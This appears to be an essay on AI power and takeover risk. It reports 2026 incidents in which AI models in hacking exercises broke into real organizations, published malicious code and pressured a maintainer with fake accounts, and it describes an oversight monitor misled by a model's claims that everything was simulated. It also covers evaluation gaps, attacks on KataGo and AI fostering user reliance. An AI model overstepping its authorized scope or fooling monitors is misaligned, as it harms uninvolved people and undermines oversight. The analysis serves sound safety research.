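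Thorstad makes a similar assumption about foresight. He writes that AI agents would have to be "so utterly unconcerned with the consequences" that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in exchange for power. That is true of an agent that foresees the consequences. The Tlaxcalans who joined Cortés cared about their own future, but few can have foreseen Spanish rule. AI systems that each sought a modest amount of power, for reasons their owners approved of, could likewise contribute to an outcome none of them would have chosen. Thorstad's criticism gives good reason to doubt that AI will want to rule, but it does not apply to control that AI gains without wanting it.

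## AI models that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, several AI models broke into the computers of real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Nothing suggests that any of them was trying to do more than finish the exercise. Anthropic learned of its cases only weeks or months later, and then told victims that had not noticed the break-ins.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data called the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to learn how good a model is at hacking, so it turns off the safeguards that normally block such requests. In the prompts, Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic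 and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. It contacted the affected organizations on July 27 and by July 30 had reached two of the three, neither of which had detected anything.

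That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. The incident happened in January and came to light in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | What it did | When Anthropic noticed | Had the target noticed? |
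|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | Took over an outside machine and read one person's private information | August, about seven months later | Anthropic does not say |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | July 24 | No, as far as Anthropic knew |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security firm's database | July 24 | No, as far as Anthropic knew, but the package registry removed the package within an hour |
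| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company | Broke into one organization's systems, then stopped | July 24 | No, as far as Anthropic knew |

Three of the models turned to real systems after they lost access to their assigned target or failed to break into it. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise eight times before the session ran out, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. The internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it wasn't.

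Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It based this partly on the computers showing the year as 2026, which was the actual year.

Anthropic believes these attacks would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models used basic, well-known methods, so a competent human hacker could probably have broken in too. Anthropic already knew the models could hack but had failed to notice that they could reach systems outside the exercise.

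### The British test, and cases at Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July, but this time the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

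The maintainer rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. The activity began on July 25, according to the technical report that Willison quotes on his weblog. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the discovery to July 28, when its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. So AISI noticed within days, much sooner than Anthropic had.

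*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of the incident, cites similar cases at other developers. In August, Meta disclosed one from a third-party test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. In September, Google said one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems.

### Telling the model that its target was real

In takeover arguments, situational awareness usually makes an AI more dangerous. In these tests it should have made the models safer, because a model that knew it was attacking real people would have had a reason to stop. If the models attacked only because they didn't know the targets were real, telling them should have prevented the attacks.

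Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the British incident in a simulation. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses instead of internet access.

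With all 16 clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only made preparations. But when the researchers asked it directly, it said more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, even with only about four clarifications. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would cause harm. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, there was a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all of them Anthropic's.

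Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own incidents by editing the transcripts and letting the models carry on from there.

| Model | What the researchers added | What the model then did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and uninvolved | Continued in 25 of 25 runs | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Mythos 5 | The same, plus an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 runs | Järviniemi and colleagues |
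| Mythos 5 | Signs that the package registry was real | Continued about as often as before | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet | Gave up its original route every time, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before | Anthropic |
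| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23% of runs, mostly just reading | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Stopped completely | Anthropic |

Telling a model what it was allowed to do changed its behaviour more reliably than giving it evidence about what was real. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example because it usually recognized that its target was real. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it said every time that its actions were not authorized.

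A single flat statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment, but 16 clarifications did not stop it in AISI's. The difference may be partly due to timing. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a summary of earlier work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic and AISI were also replaying different attacks, which may also account for some of the difference.

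### Honest mistake or recklessness

In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The models had wrong information and arguably drew a reasonable conclusion from it. Hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the target is real.

By September it had changed its mind and blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

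The evidence against an honest mistake is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident without context, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized only about 1% as real. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might affect real systems. By the time it published, it almost never acknowledged this, even though the evidence that the systems were real had become stronger.

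Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar slant in 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked if the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, although honest mistakes should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, but plenty of human programmers keep such files.

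Some of this bias may come from training. Models do much of their training in simulations, where "this isn't real" is the correct conclusion, and Anthropic suspects this makes them too ready to reach it. The company also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable. It now calls that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

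The other models behaved better. The internal model always gave up when Anthropic let it do so without penalty soon after its target went down. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times and kept going only because the command was broken, although it never asked whether it had permission to attack the machines it found instead. A mistaken picture of the situation and the lack of a working way to quit explain much of what these two models did. Recklessness better explains what Mythos 5 did, and Anthropic's revised judgment looks right. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considered the model's conduct in the British test severe.

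True information about its target often failed to stop Mythos 5. The evidence doesn't prove that the model secretly knew the truth. Anthropic's tools for interpreting its internal activations found hints of doubts that it never wrote down, but the company calls these hints inconclusive.

### Whether newer models behave better

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that tempted them to attack an uninvolved third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later models did this much less often: Opus 5 in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

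Both trends are hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models expressed suspicion that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. They may have become better behaved, or just better at recognizing this kind of test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. GPT-5.5's clean record is partly due to circumstances, because when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm to anyone.

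In a separate simulation, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Opus 5 and 33% with Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so the result is hard to apply to real systems.

### How serious the incidents were

The known damage was small. Opus 4.7 exposed several hundred rows of a company's data, and Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security firms that deliberately collect suspicious software. In Anthropic's four incidents, each model worked alone, stuck to its task and did not try to hide what it had done. No model gained lasting power over anyone. The models had been told to hack something, and Anthropic thinks attacks like these are unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has agreed to an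 independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

The incidents are therefore very weak evidence about takeover, but they show that a serious action can go unnoticed by everyone involved. The internal model took more than 400 actions between starting to break into other systems and recognizing a real company. Throughout, it treated its victims as part of the exercise, Anthropic did not know that it had left the exercise, and the victims, as far as Anthropic could learn, did not know that anyone was in their systems.

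Closer monitoring might not have helped with Mythos 5. Anthropic later ran the transcript through an automated monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor had accepted Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

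## What capability evaluations can miss

The hacking exercises that went wrong in 2026 were capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do rather than what it tends to do. Developers rely on them to find dangerous abilities before anyone uses them. But they cover only abilities that someone thought to test for, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability.

### Why a failed test proves little

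In a typical evaluation, testers choose an ability that worries them, such as hacking, and write tasks that require it. They give the model instructions and tools, let it try each task one or more times, and grade the results. If the score is above a level the developer set in advance, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release.

A model that breaks into a test machine can break into machines of that kind, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with those instructions and tools in that number of attempts. A model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt would fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty, so testers who see 100 failures can't confidently rule out a 3% chance. If users made 10,000 attempts, such a model would succeed about 300 times.

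This calculation assumes that users will be no better than the testers at getting the model to perform. Evaluators use the word *elicitation* for the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance. Much of this work is building a *scaffold*, software around the model that might split a task into steps, run the code the model writes, or make it check its answers.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) measured how much a scaffold can improve a model's performance. Various AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Over 72 runs, its score rose by an average of 0.275, or 27.5 percentage points if a perfect score is 1, and every run beat its score without a scaffold. The model itself had not changed, so testing it alone would have underestimated what it could do. Stronger models gained less because they had fewer errors to correct, and a clumsy scaffold could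 spoil answers they already got right.

A published score therefore depends on the testers' skill as well as the model's. For this reason, METR treats its own published results as reasonable lower bounds, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found elicitation made more difference on some tasks than moving to a newer version of the model. It concludes that a statement about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

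Better prompting can also reveal abilities in a model that is already on sale. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, in May 2026 the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce a celebrated result that OpenAI had just announced from an unreleased model. Ma had an easier task than OpenAI, because someone who knows that a solution exists can keep pushing the model towards it. Neither had fully explained how they got their results, so it was unclear how much help each model needed. But the public model could apparently have produced the result earlier if somebody had prompted it in the right way.

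### The weakness that Go ratings did not show

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, released in 2019, became the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself and chooses each move by examining many possible continuations.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The new program could see how KataGo would respond in any position, but had no access to its internal workings. The new program first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked that trick and trained their program again.

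This time the attacker learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't detect the danger until one move before losing the ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

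The attacker was otherwise a terrible player. Amateurs could beat it, it beat KataGo, and KataGo beat human professionals. Ratings can't represent this circle, because they put all players on one scale and predict results from the gap between them. In the Elo system, for example, a player rated 800 points below an opponent should win about one game in a hundred. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents justified its high rating, but those opponents did not play like the attacker.

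Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other people used the trick to beat several other leading programs.

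As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo for about three years. The weaker side had a way to win that neither side knew about. It clearly decided the games, because no human could otherwise expect to beat KataGo. But people needed a machine to find it, and training that machine took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

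In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, but it began winning again after the researchers trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds.

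| KataGo's defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo examined per move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice against the trick, version of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice against the trick, version of December 2023 | 91% | 512 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Practice against the trick, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
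| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 | Tseng and colleagues |

The win rates aren't directly comparable, because KataGo is harder to beat when it examines more positions. The 91% came from a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The other new attackers used variations on the ring that would be no harder for a human to handle than the original. For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues gave KataGo a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does.

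Anyone who tested the defended Go programs by replaying the old attack would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. The Royal Navy's rule about citrus juice failed in a similar way when the navy applied it to limes. More practice might make new attacks too hard to find, and Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go should also have favoured defence, because the rules are fixed and the programs are much better than people.

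### Abilities that appeared when somebody asked

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given the model. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the problems OpenAI gave the model.

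One manuscript addresses whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with complete proofs that a computer had checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error in one also invalidated two others that relied on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

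OpenAI already knew that its models could do this sort of work. In August it had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which an earlier version of one of its models solved ten problems that had seen no major progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The October release gave an approximate total, so outsiders could estimate a success rate.

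The October results mainly showed how widely the ability extended. Nobody could have predicted which 372 problems the model would make reportable progress on. The other 3,600 or so are not necessarily beyond it, since it usually tried each only once. Leech and colleagues report that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, so a longer attempt or a better prompt might solve more.

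Some of the problems AI has solved were easier than people thought. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, which helps keep it unsolved. Evaluators could make the same mistake by leaving out tasks that look hopeless for current models. Asking a model what it can do is unreliable, since models' descriptions of their own abilities mostly describe language models in general.

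Hacking skills also improved faster than testers expected. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to exploit security flaws, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In one test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

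Anthropic's researchers were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into the parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026). Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected technology and security companies (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

The evaluations worked in this case because Anthropic was already testing for hacking. It noticed the jump in hacking ability before release, even though it had not aimed for one. Hacking is also close enough to programming that the connection is fairly clear. Similar training might improve an ability with no obvious connection to programming, and then there might be no test for it.

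Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated, and who argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. That would mean the ability was more widespread than the announcement suggested, but it wouldn't cast doubt on the ability itself. AISI also found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models, and observed it carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to do so. AISI has had to keep writing harder tests since 2023, because a test stops being informative once a model solves nearly all of it. Mythos Preview had already solved nearly all of Anthropic's own capture-the-flag exercises.

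### How well measures of state power predict who wins

Political scientists have spent decades trying to measure the strength of states, and they can check their measures against historical outcomes. The usual measure is the Composite Indicator of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world total in six categories. *The Balance of Power and War* lists these as military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. To compare two rivals, researchers calculate a *capability ratio* from the two scores.

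Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of military disputes between states. They found it "barely better than random guessing".

Averaging is part of the problem because it discards information. Suppose one country has 9% of the world's total population, 9% of its urban population, and 3% of each remaining measure. Another has 9% of the world's military spending, 9% of its steel production, and 3% of each remaining measure. Both score 5%, so their capability ratio is one to one, even though few generals would consider them equally strong.

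Carroll and Kenkel instead gave the components as separate inputs to a group of machine-learning models. The models learned from past disputes which combinations tended to go with victory. Carroll and Kenkel then combined the models' predictions into the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which estimates how likely each side is to win if the two fight. The score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio did, using the same data.

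Ten times a very small improvement may still be modest. If the capability ratio removed 2% of the error in random guessing, for example, a measure ten times better would remove only 20%. The new score is also based on just the six components, none of which would have shown that a Caribbean garrison was immune to yellow fever or that Britain could borrow at 3%.

There may also be a limit to how well any such score can predict the outcomes of disputes. If one state is obviously stronger, the weaker one has reason to settle before a dispute turns military, as Fearon's bargaining model suggests. The disputes left in the data would then be the ones that were hardest to predict, so the capability ratio may be a better guide to strength in general than its record suggests.

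An average over many AI benchmarks has the same fault as the composite indicator. Two models can have the same overall score even if one is far better at the few tasks that matter in a particular contest. Publishing the separate scores would help, as would checking which ones predict results outside the test, such as finding flaws in real software.

### Searching for abilities that are not on the list

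Most lists of dangerous capabilities, including the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues examined, contain what people already fear. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue that the greatest risk may come from unplanned uses of a technology and their long-term effects, more than from failing to foresee the technology. For example, manufacturers designed small quadcopter drones for photography and hobbyists, but soldiers in Ukraine used them to direct artillery and drop grenades. Surprises like this don't require a hostile inventor, and Langan Riekhof and Lin think some could happen without any human intention.

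Developers could spend part of their testing budget looking for capabilities without a particular danger in mind. They could give a model thousands of varied tasks, as OpenAI did in mathematics, and have other models build scaffolds for it. Testers should write down the score they expect on each kind of task before seeing the results. Large errors in these predictions would show where they had misjudged the model, and the written record would prevent anyone from claiming later that they had expected the results.

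Two teams could also search separately and use the overlap in their findings to estimate how much both missed, similar to how ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 unexpected abilities and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of what the first team found. If it has also found half of all the unexpected abilities, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so both have missed about five. The estimate will be too low if the teams tend to overlook the same things, so at least one should come from outside the company.

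Testers also need to examine the whole system that will be in use, including the model's tools, permissions and network connections. A test of the model alone would not have revealed the internet connection in Anthropic's exercises. Developers should repeat the test whenever the tools, permissions or connections change.

Testing has to continue after release, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. According to Willison, Anthropic reported in late July 2026, when Mythos Preview was almost four months old, that it had used the model to discover cryptographic weaknesses. The researchers had spent $100,000 on computing and told the model that they were not looking for easy finds. Testers have to try new methods of attack as well as rerun the old tests, as the Go defences show.

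Developers could record when a system first became available, when each unexpected ability or weakness was discovered, and who discovered it. The delay was about three years for KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups and under four months for Mythos Preview's cryptographic work. With enough of these dates, a developer could judge how reassuring a month without discoveries after release should be. But the record would understate the typical delay because it would leave out everything that nobody has found yet.

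Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the full set of 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A large developer can afford that more easily than a university or a small evaluation group.

Grading answers can be harder than producing them. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems. It initially thought its answer to one of them was probably correct, but concluded it was wrong after experts studied it (OpenAI, 2026). Computer-checked proofs largely solve the grading problem in mathematics, but no program can check whether a political strategy would work. Searching for dangerous abilities can also do damage, as the 2026 hacking tests did, and a scaffold that reveals such an ability would help anyone who wanted to misuse it.

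Nobody can test for everything, so a developer should not treat a clean set of results as proof that a model is safe. But a broader search can still find a great deal, as it did with KataGo. Testers can begin with the abilities that would do the most harm and that outsiders could bring out most easily.

Some precautions also work against abilities that nobody has identified. A developer can release a model to a few users first, limit what it can access, and investigate when it succeeds more often than anyone predicted. The developer could act on an unexplained run of successes, as the Spanish acted on the timing of yellow fever, if someone is tracking the model's results and has the authority to stop it.

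## How AI could concentrate power without a plan

Capability evaluations usually examine one model at a time. But people could still lose power to AI systems that each pass their tests, if enough firms and governments hand decisions to them for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed. Control might then shift to the systems or to the few people who own them.

### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described two ways this might happen. The first arises because trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to measure how well a message helps Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected measurable goals to displace the ones people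 actually care about.

For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first the system might do this by preventing crime. Later it might switch to hiding failures and discouraging complaints because that works better. Officials could improve how they measured success for a while, but Christiano thought such systems would eventually become too complex for people to correct unaided. Meanwhile people might be getting richer, and well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. He doubted there would be a clear moment when most people agreed there was a problem.

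His second route involves something closer to intent. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because performing well in training would help them gain it. They would remain useful until a war or a serious cyberattack caused many automated systems to fail at once, and would then stop cooperating. Christiano also noted that if people fix small failures promptly, they might never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

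### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that does not depend on AI seeking influence. The title refers to humans losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI seizing power.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also have influence because institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

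AI could weaken people's influence over the economy. A firm replaces some workers because its competitors are doing so. As more firms follow, less of the economy's income goes to wages, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Workers also stop learning skills that AI may soon supply, which speeds up the change. Wages are a poor warning sign because, in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

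Taxes show the effect on governments most clearly. Suppose a government collects 100 a year in taxes, 80 from people's work and spending and 20 from AI companies. A policy that reduces what people earn and spend by 10% costs the government 8. If AI later does most of the work, so that 20 comes from people and 80 from AI companies, the same policy costs it only 2. Officials may care about citizens as much as before, but the government loses less money by neglecting them.

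Soldiers and police also limit governments, because they can refuse orders. Automated forces would remove that limit, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue while AI systems did most of the work of drafting and applying laws. The Mughal emperor and the nawab likewise remained the rulers of Bengal in name after the East India Company took over tax collection.

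In the milder version of this future, people stay well off but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities. Government payments could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then rely on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them.

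The main real-world comparison for this argument is with states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive losing some of the incentives that helped create them. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so no existing country tests the whole argument.

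### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out politics. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's accumulative one, in which smaller AI harms build up to a collapse. In his view, both describe feedback that makes things worse and ignore feedback that could slow or reverse the process. People who lose jobs or influence can organize, strike, elect different leaders or fight. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds, so a failure in one could warn the others.

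Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is coming. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before AI has the abilities people fear. He calls this a *social singularity*, a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity.

Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. To the question of whether people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it, they reply that the pressures in different areas reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and public persuasion, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. They consider government regulation as a counterweight, so Jedlička somewhat overstates how much they leave out. But they say little about organized resistance.

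The disagreement depends largely on timing. A strike works only while an employer still needs the strikers, so people have most of their bargaining power early, when the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička is right that power is unlikely to concentrate smoothly and without opposition. But opposition doesn't guarantee a better result, because a government facing unrest may hurry to automate its police.

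People who hand power to AI may be able to take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people. People who can still replace an AI system or change its role keep an important form of control. Showing that they would lose this control permanently requires explaining why every realistic way of regaining it would fail. Existing scenarios explain this less well than they explain why people would delegate.

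### Reliance on AI advice

The best data on how people defer to AI come from private conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Some users asked Claude dozens of times to write romantic messages for them, and appeared to send the messages unchanged.

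Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, though a change in who was giving ratings might explain it. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average.

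These figures fall far short of measuring power in society. They mostly describe what a conversation could do to someone, because the researchers seldom saw what the user did next. The study also covers individuals using a consumer product, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with firms and governments. If a finance ministry handed most of its work to an AI system that gave accurate advice and followed every instruction, it might lose the ability to do the work itself, even though no conversation would count as distorting anything.

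The approval ratings matter more, since developers often use them in training. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice. In each round, ε changes to

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the AI's messages build reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η stays at 0.10 and δ at 0.05, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice in about 54% of decisions after ten rounds. The share eventually levels off at η / (η + δ), or two-thirds.

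An AI rewarded for approval can do better by making people rely on it, but only if the relationship lasts long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort. In one of Oberman's examples, the best policy never builds reliance in a session of fifteen rounds but does in a session of sixteen. This can happen without the AI wanting to control anybody, as long as reliance increases its reward. A safety test with short sessions would miss the behaviour. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own.

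### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

Power could also concentrate in one AI company. If AI speeds up research, a leading company can use its best models to build better ones, and may pull away from its competitors before anyone, including its own managers, knows how far ahead it is. The best evidence on whether AI speeds up research comes from METR, an independent evaluator.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's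 version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
| Same data, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times | Brinsa |

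METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old one. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. He also warns that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work.

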